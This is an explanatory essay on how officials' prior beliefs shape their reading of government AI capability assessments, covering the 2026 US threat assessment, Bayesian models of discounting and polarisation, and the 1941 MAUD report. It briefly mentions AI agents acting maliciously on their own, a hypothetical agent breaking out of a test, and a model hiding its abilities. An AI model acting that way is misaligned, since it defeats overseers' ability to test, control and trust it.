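# How recipients' prior beliefs shape government assessments of AI capabilities and warnings

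## How AI assessments reach the officials who decide

An AI capability assessment is a judgement of what an AI system or programme can do now, or will be able to do by a given date. Intelligence agencies, government test institutes, AI companies and outside experts make these assessments. Officials and politicians read them before deciding whether to change export controls, safety rules or military spending. Some assessments amount to a warning, which is a message that a harmful development is likely enough to call for a decision now. The producer is whoever makes the assessment or gives the warning, and the recipient is the official or politician who reads it and may act on it.

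An official's prior is the probability she gives a claim before reading a report about it. How far the report should shift that probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A test result that only a dangerous model could produce has a high ratio. A warning that an agency would issue every spring regardless of events has a ratio close to one and should barely shift the probability. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the ratio into a new probability, which the official compares with her action threshold, the probability above which she thinks acting is better than waiting. Two officials can agree that a danger has a one in ten probability and still disagree about whether to act, because one thinks acting has little downside and the other thinks it would give China the lead.

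Discounting means giving a report less weight than its producer thinks it deserves. It can be right to do so, since producers exaggerate and make mistakes. Filtering is the part of a report's effect, or lack of effect, that comes from the recipient's beliefs rather than the report's evidence. It can also increase a report's effect, as when a reader who already expects catastrophe takes a report with little evidence as proof. A miss is a real danger that nobody acted on, and a false alarm is a warning or action where no danger existed.

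### From collection to decision

The *Annual Threat Assessment* that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March 2026 makes a good specimen, because Congress requires it by law and anyone can read it. Collection comes first. For this edition the agencies used information available up to 14 March. What they look for depends partly on instructions from above. In July 2025 the White House issued its AI Action Plan, a programme for "winning the AI race", and researchers at IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew attention to its request that several agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.)

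Analysts then turn the material into judgements. The National Academies call this sensemaking, the use of expertise to understand whatever material an analyst has access to, and add that much of the work is classified. The National Intelligence Council compiled the threat assessment, working with all the intelligence agencies and the wider government. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies.

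On 18 March, ODNI released the document and Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, presented it to the Senate intelligence committee. In her prepared statement, she called the briefing a statutory duty (Gabbard, 2026). She briefed the House intelligence committee the next day and told members that they were hearing the agencies' assessments, not her personal opinions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

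The page that accompanies ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists a wide group of recipients: the President, his Cabinet, policymakers and service members. A much smaller group makes AI policy. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, three men wrote the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, then the President's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that Kratsios's office led the work and oversees the plan. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reported progress on most of the 103 recommendations by the plan's first anniversary. The group changed again in October 2026. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of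 AI Espionage*, reported that Jay Clayton, who now holds Gabbard's old post as Director of National Intelligence, also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, so he both heads the agencies that produce the assessments and receives them.

In an article on how officials use intelligence analysis, Margolis proposes a model with four stages and four types of use. He tries to explain why officials differ from one another and why the same official may use analysis differently over time. We can therefore infer little about a report's effect from the fact that officials received it.

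Besides the intelligence agencies, government bodies that test AI models produce assessments. These include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists what CAISI and the security agencies might examine under the plan, including biosecurity, deepfakes, weak points in critical infrastructure and foreign AI systems used in the United States. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adds that testers would look at how powerful models might behave unpredictably as well as how people might misuse them.

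AI laboratories know their own unreleased models better than any government does, but they also have money at stake. The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, recalls that in October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would favour them. Klippenstein points out that LeCun had an interest too, as an advocate of models that anyone may download. An official can reasonably discount both camps, but must then rely on someone else, usually outside experts, who mostly work from what companies choose to publish.

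### What the judgement rests on

Most capability assessments rely on four kinds of evidence. The most direct is test scores, which a tester produces by giving a model a fixed list of tasks and counting the successes. A score shows what the model did under those conditions, but not what it would do with better tools. Testers also cannot score a model they cannot access.

Computing power is an indirect measure of AI capability. If an analyst knows how many advanced chips a country has, she can estimate how large a model its companies could train. The U.S. Intelligence Community relies on this link when it describes advanced semiconductors as the base of the most advanced AI research. The inference fails when engineers learn to do more with fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have done.

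Officials assessing rival countries often ask for a lag, such as how many months after an American model a Chinese one reached the same level. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates of three to six months, and one closer to seven from the research group Epoch AI. It also acknowledges that outsiders see little of the models Chinese laboratories have not published. The lag between published models may therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between each side's best models. The article mainly argues that the lag matters less than which armed forces put AI to use fastest. A reader who accepts this will care more about evidence of military adoption than about the lag.

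Forecasts are the weakest of the four and the hardest to do without, because decisions about AI concern systems that do not exist yet. They also change quickly. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive as soon as the following year. The March threat assessment covers threats "primarily during the next year", so if those experts are right, superintelligent AI could arrive at the end of that period or just after it.

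### About 370 words in 34 pages

The AI section of the March assessment runs to about 370 words on pages 12 and 13. Two of its sentences deal directly with China's AI. In the first, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. In the second, the Intelligence Community says China is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to drive AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad. The overview of China on page 21 adds that Beijing is speeding up efforts to depend less on America for semiconductors and AI.

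Two more sentences concern control. According to one, "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. According to the other, defence and intelligence applications are risky enough to need "careful human engineering" before anyone deploys them broadly. The rest covers AI in general, its use in recent wars to influence targeting, and the importance of chips.

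The AI part gives no test score, no figure for computing power and no estimate of the lag. The 2030 date describes what China wants, not what it will be able to do. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies estimate that more than 3,000 missiles could threaten the American homeland today and more than 16,000 could by 2035, and that al-Qa'ida has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. They use "probably" and "almost certainly" on many pages, but neither appears in the AI part. The section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

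The passage on control is hardly a warning by the definitions above, because it contains an instruction ("it is essential") but no estimate of how likely a loss of control is or when it might happen. As a capability assessment of China, it is little more than a ranking.

### Where the reader's beliefs enter

A recipient's beliefs can shape an assessment before analysts start writing, by influencing which questions they are asked. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* (2026) includes Gabbard's statement to the Senate that the assessment follows the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy. The assessment accordingly opens with the border, drugs, gangs and migration. This is legitimate, since agencies exist to answer the government's questions. But a subject that ranks low gets fewer collectors and fewer pages, and readers can then mistake its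 short treatment for a finding that it matters less. AI did not rank especially low in this edition. It comes right after the chapter on the homeland and before the chapter on military, space and cyber threats.

Readers' prior beliefs also affect how they interpret the answer. Klippenstein, writing in September, took its brevity as a sign of sound judgement. He argues that nearly everyone else in the debate has something to sell, while spy agencies, though "far from immune to threat inflation", don't mention extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. By his account, they think AI magnifies threats that already exist. His point about inflation has some force, because restraint is more informative when it comes from a body that habitually exaggerates.

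The text supports Klippenstein less well than he claims. He quotes three passages as the "sum total" of what the agencies say about AI's dangers. He leaves out a sentence on page 12, in which they write that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks" that need serious analysis and mitigation "from the outset", which goes further than saying that AI magnifies old risks. The Department of Homeland Security assessment that he cites as the most recent dates from September 2024, which is very old for this subject. He also relies on RAND, the Pentagon-funded think tank. As summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, its researchers found that extinction through AI would be extremely difficult but possible, and they wanted stronger safety planning.

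Others read the same document as an understatement. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, argued that it plays down the urgency of technological threats by omitting subjects such as AI-driven disinformation. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) makes the broader complaint that it understates the threat from America's adversaries and cyber risks. On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, likened advanced AI to nuclear weapons, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on the news agency AFP. That comparison is far graver than anything in the March text. But Ratcliffe was talking about rivals, theft and cyber security, so his remark gives little support to the view that AI may escape human control. AFP took it as support for the administration's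 tough line on the release of new models.

Outside the document, the evidence on loss of control is mixed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, then points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously and on their own. The report's view supports Klippenstein about the present, but the recent cases are a reason not to apply a one-year document's conclusions to later years.

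These readers also compare the assessment with different things, which is easy to mistake for a difference in priors. Klippenstein compares it with alarming headlines. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares it with the two previous editions and finds AI treated "far more prominently". That finding is open to argument, since Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, described AI and biotechnology as a major focus of the 2024 edition. The brevity seems to be weak evidence of how much danger the agencies saw, because these 370 words might have come from agencies that saw little danger or from worried agencies that had no agreed estimate or were saving one for the classified briefing that the National Intelligence Council offers in the foreword.

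How a recipient responds to an assessment also depends on their beliefs about the consequences of acting. An official who wants to move quickly can cite the March text's phrase about "first-mover advantage", while one who wants to be careful can cite its phrase about managing risk before deployment. Both can accept the whole text and still order opposite actions. Officials can also act without relying on this document. In June, the government temporarily made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5, because of concerns about those particular systems.

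### Filtering and the failures that resemble it

Officials may fail to heed a danger because their prior beliefs led them to discount the evidence, but three other failures can produce the same result. The agencies may have collected no evidence. The producer of the assessment may have had good material and judged it wrongly, which usually becomes clear only afterwards. Or the assessment may have been politicised, meaning that its producer bent it to suit a policy, whether by choice or under pressure. Showing that a recipient's beliefs filtered a report requires the report itself, some sign that the recipient took it in, and a comparison with how a reader with different beliefs interpreted it, or would have.

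Intelligence on AI can be hard to collect. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the U.S. Intelligence Community acknowledges that dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, make it harder to detect new developments and follow their progress. This statement is not specific to AI, but unpublished Chinese models pose the same difficulty. Evidence about loss of control is hard to collect for a different reason, because much of it is held by American laboratories and the institutes that test their models, and foreign intelligence collection is poorly suited to obtaining it.

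The omission of disinformation in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell why a topic was left out. At the 2024 hearing, according to Defense One, the intelligence chiefs talked at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. There was no meaningful mention of it in the 2026 hearing or document. Between the two hearings, the Trump administration and its party dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. A collection failure is unlikely, because the agencies had examples two years earlier and Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, described the threat publicly the day before the 2026 hearing. The agencies may have judged that the threat had shrunk, though they did not write that.

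The remaining explanations are politicisation and a recipient whose priorities kept the question off the list. The timing fits both, and so does the tone of the document, which credits Trump by name with sealing the Mexican border and calming India and Pakistan. The administration's own Action Plan is evidence against simple censorship, since according to Steptoe it suggests deepfakes and malign foreign influence as subjects for testing. Gabbard's assurance that she was not giving her own opinions does not help much, because a director would offer it in either case. Earlier drafts, the instructions to the analysts or the classified version might show which explanation is right.

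## Formal models of how the same report is read differently

An official who disbelieved a report can leave the same record as one who believed it but saw no reason to act. A little arithmetic helps to distinguish the two cases. It also shows how much honest readers of the same report can disagree because their prior beliefs differed.

Suppose an intelligence agency reports that a rival country's best AI model has reached the frontier. Three officials read the report and agree about how good the agency is. If the claim is true, there is an 80 percent chance that the agency would send such a report, and if it is false, a 20 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

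odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report

The report multiplies each official's odds by 4. An official with a prior of 50 percent goes from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. One with a prior of 10 percent goes from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 percent, and one with a prior of 2 percent goes from 1:49 to 4:49, or 8 percent.

Each reader has multiplied her odds by four, so none has dismissed the report. But the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities has grown from 48 percentage points to 72. That gap is due entirely to filtering rather than to mistakes.

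The official at 10 percent would need a ratio of 9 to think the claim as likely as not, and the official at 2 percent would need 49. Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA on how analysts think, similarly observes in *Perception* that people need more information, and less ambiguous information, to recognise something they do not expect. He was describing how people perceive, but the odds show that a careful reader should also require stronger evidence from a report when its claim is improbable.

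### When acting is better than waiting

Let C be the cost of acting when there was no danger, and L the loss from failing to act when there was. If an official puts the probability of the danger at p, acting exposes her to an average cost of (1 − p) × C and waiting to an average cost of p × L. Acting is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, p*. If L is three times C, the threshold is 25 percent, so the official at 31 percent acts and the official at 8 percent waits. If L equals C, the threshold is 50 percent and the official at 31 percent waits too, although her belief has not changed.

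L has to be the net loss, which is the damage minus what acting would have cost. If the danger would do damage worth 3C and preventing it costs C, L is 2C and the threshold is 33 percent, so the official at 31 percent just falls short of acting. Real estimates of C and L are much rougher than that.

An observer who sees an official wait learns only that the probability she gave the report was below her threshold for acting. She may have thought the report was nonsense, or thought it quite likely true but the remedy too expensive. Acting doesn't prove belief either. An official who thinks the loss would be twenty times the cost has a threshold just under 5 percent, so she acts at 8 percent even though she thinks the claim is very likely false. To show that an official disbelieved a report, a historian needs to know what she thought the stakes were, or needs a record of her opinion of the claim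 itself. The distinction also matters to the producers of reports, because if an official is waiting because she thinks the cost, C, is large, another test result will not reduce it.

### Sources that would warn anyway

So far the officials have trusted the agency completely. Suppose instead they think there is an even chance that it would issue a warning whether or not the claim is true, perhaps because its managers fear being blamed for failing to warn. If the claim is true, the probability of a warning is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If the claim is false, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4 to 1.5.

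| Prior | After the report, if officials trust the agency fully | After the report, if there is an even chance that it always warns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 2% | 8% | 3% |

If the threshold for acting is 25 percent, the official who started at 10 percent would have acted on the trusted report but waits after reading this one.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, generalize this calculation. Their reader mixes two accounts of where a signal came from, the official one and her own suspicion, and weights them by her degree of trust. They prove that a person behaves exactly like this if she obeys every rule of Bayesian updating in their system except the rule that only the ratio of the chances matters. With full trust, a report that has an 8 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false is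 worth as much as one with chances of 80 and 20 percent. With half trust, the first report's chances become 54 and 51 percent, and the ratio is barely above 1. Their everyday example is an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam. An official who half trusts a source will discount its startling reports about AI for the same reason. What looks like a biased reading may therefore be ordinary distrust, though Noor and Yang want anyone who offers that excuse to accept its testable consequences.

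The warning also lowers officials' trust in the agency, especially if their prior is low. Each official starts with even odds that the agency is trustworthy or that it always warns. An agency that always warns was certain to send this warning. For an official with a prior of 10 percent, a trustworthy agency had a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26, of sending it, so her trust falls from 50 percent to 0.26 / 1.26, or 21 percent. For an official with a prior of 90 percent, that probability was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, and her trust falls only to 0.74 / 1.74, or 43 percent.

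Both officials lose some trust in the agency because they assume an unreliable agency would always sound the alarm. Under a different assumption, trust can rise. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which an unreliable source in effect flips a coin. If the officials in the example assume this instead, the one at 10 percent lowers her trust to 34 percent and the one at 90 percent raises hers to 60 percent.

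In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) model how media firms slant their reports towards their customers' priors to build a reputation. Readers who cannot check a source's quality directly think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the firms. The article is about news, but an intelligence agency or a test institute also needs its readers' good opinion, so its reports could gradually become politicised without anyone ordering it. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less slant where readers get independent evidence of the truth. That offers some reassurance for claims about what an AI model can do today, which a second tester can check, but very little for claims about superintelligence.

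Collins and colleagues also describe a harsher model, by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can be anti-reliable, meaning that its reports are evidence against what they claim. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) sets out its two central equations. If r is the source's average reliability in the reader's eyes, its report has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r). After each report the reader also revises r, upwards if she found the claim plausible and downwards if she did not. Suppose an official with a prior of 10 percent treats every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the first warning has a ratio of 1 and leaves her belief at 10 percent, but she lowers r to 0.37. When the source repeats the warning, the ratio is 0.58 and her belief drops to 6 percent. After the same two warnings, an official who started at 90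 percent rises to 94.

Taking a report as evidence against its own claim is sensible only if the source is wrong more than half the time. Still, Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people do revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* splits reliability into bias and expertise, which is useful for judging AI laboratories because they have both inside knowledge and money at stake.

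### Readers who move apart

Belief polarisation occurs when people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more certain. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* when this response is rational and when it is not, though many have treated it as plainly irrational.

If two readers agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects it, they must revise their beliefs in the same direction. This is why the three officials at the start all raised their estimates. Readers can rationally revise their beliefs in opposite directions when they disagree about a further fact that affects what the evidence means. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black,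 so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

They apply this to the best-known study of polarisation, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite findings about deterrence. Both groups became surer of their own view. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter who is 80 percent sure that the penalty deters, and equally sure that most experts wrongly believe it does not. She suspects that experts' studies lean towards what experts believe, which gives her a reason to distrust the study that contradicts her view but not the one that supports it. With their figures, reading both studies raises her confidence that the penalty deters from 80 to about 88 percent, and lowers that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs from 20 to about 12 percent. They argue that the original data cannot rule out this kind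 of reasoning, but do not claim that the participants used it.

Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while opponents thought that a safe plant would not have any. Two officials who read that an AI agent broke out of a test and that engineers stopped it could reach opposite conclusions in the same way. More detail about the incident would not settle their disagreement, which is about what a safe system looks like.

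When Jern and colleagues filled suitable three-variable models with random probabilities, about 5 to 12 percent of trials produced rational divergence. Rational divergence is therefore more than a fluke, but it can't be assumed whenever people diverge. They also tested the theory on 417 people, whose answers overall shifted in the predicted direction, though many individuals' answers didn't follow the theory's rules.

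### False alarms and heeded warnings

A warning that proves false reduces trust more than one that is still unresolved. When there is no danger, the trustworthy agency in the example sends a warning 20 percent of the time, and the habitual alarmist always does. One false alarm therefore cuts the odds that the agency is trustworthy to a fifth of their previous value, which lowers an official's trust from 50 percent to 17 percent. A second false alarm lowers it to 4 percent. The next warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, so it raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to 10.2 percent. If that warning is true, she will miss the danger even though she reasoned correctly.

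Something like this happened in Israel in 1973. The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) writes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the Israeli command thought an attack more probable in May than in October, when it came. Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May and complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he could not persuade his colleagues.

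Officials can also be too hard on false alarms. If there were a real danger on 100 of 1,000 occasions, the trustworthy agency would warn of 80 of the dangers and also raise 180 false alarms, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false. An official with a threshold of 25 percent has in effect agreed to act on warnings that prove false up to three times in four, so she cannot reasonably treat one false alarm as a scandal. She should instead check whether the agency sometimes gives the all-clear, which is good evidence that it is not a source that always warns.

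Warnings that officials act on are harder to evaluate. If the action works, no harm follows whether or not the danger was real, so the absence of harm is not evidence either way. The official with a prior of 90 percent should therefore keep her trust at 43 percent. If she counts the episode as a false alarm, she wrongly cuts it to 17 percent. Betts quotes Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 war, on an attacker who cancels his plans because he has lost surprise: "successes may be indistinguishable from failures." Bad forecasters can exploit this ambiguity by claiming that they averted every danger that failed to appear. When a laboratory holds back a model after a warning and nothing happens, only independent evidence, such as tests on that model, can show whether the danger was real.

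Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people brought him predictions of war, and every year he denied them. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right in 45 of 47 years, or about 96 percent of the time, and war broke out at a rate of about 4.3 percent a year. If a world war does at least 25 times as much harm as a year of needless preparation, the threshold for preparing is at most 4 percent. On those figures he should have backed preparation every year, including the 45 in which he correctly predicted that no war would come.

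### Sound discounting and mistaken discounting

An official can reasonably give a report little weight because its claim is improbable or because the source would have sent it whether or not it was true. She can also reasonably count three agencies' reports as one if all of them rely on the same intercepted message. Lord, Ross and Lepper saw nothing wrong with doubting a report of a miraculous virgin birth more than a report of an ordinary birth. They objected to readers interpreting evidence in light of a belief and then using that evidence to strengthen the same belief.

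One mistake is to count the prior twice. The official with a 10 percent prior and half trust in the agency should end at 14 percent. But she might first reason that the claim is unlikely, so the agency is probably an alarmist, and cut her trust to 21 percent. If she then rereads the same warning with this lower trust, the ratio is 1.15 and she ends at 11 percent. Her doubt about the claim counts once as her prior and again as distrust of the agency. Jern and colleagues describe a related error, deciding that an unwelcome result is probably spurious and then ignoring it altogether. The result could still be right, so a reader who ignores it becomes overconfident.

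Ignoring precision is another mistake. Three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 64, which raises an official's estimate from 10 percent to 88 percent, or even from 2 percent to 57 percent. An official who gives all three the same weight as a single test is no longer responding to the evidence. Officials can give new evidence too much weight as well as too little. Betts notes that American decision makers' habit of fixing on the latest raw data contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. The failure over the October war a year earlier was largely the reverse, because officials disregarded fresh signs of an attack that contradicted finished assessments.

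The clearest mistake is to let no result count against one's belief. An official with a 10 percent prior who trusts the agency expects a warning with probability 0.26, which would raise her belief to 31 percent, and no warning with probability 0.74, which would lower it to just under 3 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs average exactly 10 percent. For a Bayesian, this average always equals the prior, so if one result would raise her belief, another must lower it. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether it lands on red, black or green, and they call this provably irrational. Some readers of AI tests come close to this. A sceptic may treat a worrying result as a laboratory's publicity and a reassuring one as proof of safety. An alarmed reader may treat a worrying result as proof of danger and a reassuring one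 as a sign that the model is hiding its abilities. An official can guard against this mistake by asking, before the result arrives, which result would change her mind and by how much.

In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst makes this point against rational accounts of polarisation in general. Real people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, which a standard Bayesian cannot do. His *Rational Polarization* applies the objection to Jern and colleagues by name, since different background beliefs do not answer it. Dorst argues that people whose opinions drift predictably can still be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. If he is right, the test is strong for a score measured against a standard fixed beforehand and weaker for a vague report about a foreign laboratory's intentions.

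### Officials who have no number in mind

These models assume that officials hold definite probabilities, but most officials probably do not. A minister may think a Chinese breakthrough "unlikely" without having a figure in mind. Noor and Yang do not need a figure, because they infer a person's beliefs from which options she prefers before and after a signal. This works if her preferences are consistent and enough of them can be observed. But officials make few such choices, often in committee, and the stakes change each time. As the threshold formula shows, an observer cannot infer both an official's belief and her view of the stakes from a single choice.

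A range is more realistic than a single figure. Suppose "unlikely" means between 5 and 20 percent. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves that range to between 17 and 50 percent. This includes the 25 percent threshold for acting, so the official has good reason to be undecided. A ratio of 10 moves the range to between 34 and 71 percent, so she should act regardless of where in the range she started. Producers can likewise give a range.

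The objection applies more strongly to the likelihood ratio. If an agency has reported on hundreds of missile tests, someone could estimate the 80 and 20 percent figures from its record. No agency has a record of warnings about superintelligence, so both figures would be guesses, and two careful people could guess very differently. An official who has never considered the claim also has no prior to start from. In such cases she can use the formulas to find contradictions in her stated views, but not to work out what to believe.

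### Betts on why failure is inevitable

Betts used cases like Elazar's to argue that no reorganisation will end intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. Most popular remedies, such as worst-case analysis and devil's advocates, either take time that leaders do not have or create new problems as they solve old ones. He blames leaders more than analysts for the major failures, because "authorities often hear but dismiss correct estimates".

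The odds model supports him on worst-case analysis. Suppose that after a miss the agency's managers tell analysts to warn more readily. The analysts now catch 95 percent of real dangers but also warn on half of the quiet occasions. Over the same 1,000 occasions, misses fall from 20 to 5 and false alarms rise from 180 to 450. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.9, so a warning raises an official's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to only 17. With L at three times C, acting on every warning before the change would have led to a total loss of 240C, compared with 300C from ignoring them all. After the change, acting on every warning would lead to a loss of 465C, so a sensible official would ignore the agency.

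But this does not mean that failures must stay as frequent as they are. Better sources could let the agency catch 95 percent of dangers while warning on only 5 percent of quiet occasions, leaving 5 misses and 45 false alarms. Some failures would remain, as Betts insisted again decades later. The Federation of American Scientists quotes his book *Enemies of Intelligence* on the "awful truth" that even the best systems will have big failures. In the same book, according to The American Interest (2007), he called the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons dead wrong but "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". He blamed collection more than analysis.

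Leaders should be given the same charity. A leader who dismisses a correct estimate may have had good reason for a low prior, or the estimate may have come from a source that had already been wrong twice. If an official dismisses ten false warnings and one true one, histories will mention only the true one. A list of correct estimates that leaders dismissed can't show that their psychology was at fault, because it omits the false estimates they dismissed just as firmly.

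## Historical records of technology warnings believed, doubted and exaggerated

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, concluded that an atomic bomb was possible and could be ready in about two years. The records support only part of the popular story about how the United States received this report. In that story, an American official locked the report in his safe, and the United States did nothing until a physicist crossed the Atlantic to ask why. The story is often used as an example of a true warning ignored because the recipient had a closed mind. The records also complicate several other famous cases, including some in which governments believed a warning too readily.

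### The MAUD report and Briggs's safe

The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes the physicist Mark Oliphant's account of flying to the United States in late August 1941, ostensibly to discuss radar. He called on Lyman Briggs, who chaired President Roosevelt's advisory committee on uranium, and found that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then went to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and according to another Nuclear Museum account, his message eventually reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research.

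But Bush had already seen the British findings when Oliphant brought them to Washington. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, an American liaison office in London had forwarded Bush a draft in July. Oliphant could still be right about Briggs, since the papers travelled by more than one route.

It is also unclear whether Briggs thought a bomb impossible. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that Briggs's committee named an atomic bomb as a possibility as early as 1 November 1939. In his May 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee*, the physicist Arthur Compton called for a more intensive effort and noted that Briggs wanted the same. The committee's statement and Compton's report both predate the MAUD report, so they can't show what Briggs thought of it. He might have put it in his safe because he was cautious and worried about secrecy, not because he disbelieved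 it. According to the Department of Energy, Bush and his colleague James Conant kept Briggs as chairman when they enlarged the committee, so they can't have thought him a serious obstacle at that point.

Bush and Conant mattered more than Briggs because the President listened to them. Bush had just read a disappointing American review of uranium research when the British draft arrived. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, cites a letter of 2 August 1941 in which the British physicist C. G. Darwin reported that Bush and Conant wanted to examine "whether the whole business should be continued at all". The Department of Energy writes that they "immediately went to work". The two accounts can be reconciled, because part of that work was to ask Compton for another review, with instructions to check the critical mass (the amount of uranium a bomb needs) and the destructive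 power. This was a good way for someone with a low prior to respond to a startling report.

The MAUD report's detail made it worth checking. It gave a critical mass of about ten kilograms, a method of separating uranium-235 and a schedule. Brown contrasts it with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which warned only vaguely that someone might build a powerful uranium bomb. The MAUD scientists also wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief". Bush, Conant and Roosevelt already thought highly of the people involved.

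On 9 October, Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) confirms the date. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush stressed how uncertain everything was, and Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Compton's committee reported on 6 November, estimating the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, with a note advising Bush to keep it "in your own safe".

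About ten weeks passed between the final MAUD reports and the October briefing. If Briggs had circulated his copies at once, his colleagues might have pressed Bush a few weeks earlier, though Bush would presumably still have wanted Compton to check the figures. By keeping the reports in his safe, Briggs therefore probably caused a delay of weeks rather than years.

Britain's leaders were quicker to believe the reports. Fakley's *The British Mission*, which draws on the British official history, describes how a ministry, a scientific committee and the Chiefs of Staff considered them in turn. Unofficial lobbying had persuaded Churchill to go ahead before he received their recommendations. But Brown writes that a year later Britain lacked both the steel and the skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant. The United States built the bomb, although it had taken longer to decide.

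American doubts were also partly correct. Fakley notes that the American reviewers agreed with the British about the main conclusion but were less optimistic about the bomb's effectiveness, cost and timing. The British had expected a bomb by the end of 1943, and the first test came in July 1945. They had estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million, whereas by late 1943 the Americans expected to spend more than a billion dollars. The MAUD scientists had also dismissed plutonium, which the Americans used in the Nagasaki bomb, and electromagnetic separation, which supplied much of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. An official who accepted the main conclusion but doubted the schedule, budget and choice of method would have been largely right.

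The second part of the warning was that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. This fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and the German government had set aside much of a leading institute for uranium research. The United States built the bomb partly in response to this threat, but Allied investigators learned from German papers they captured in late 1944 that it had been overestimated.

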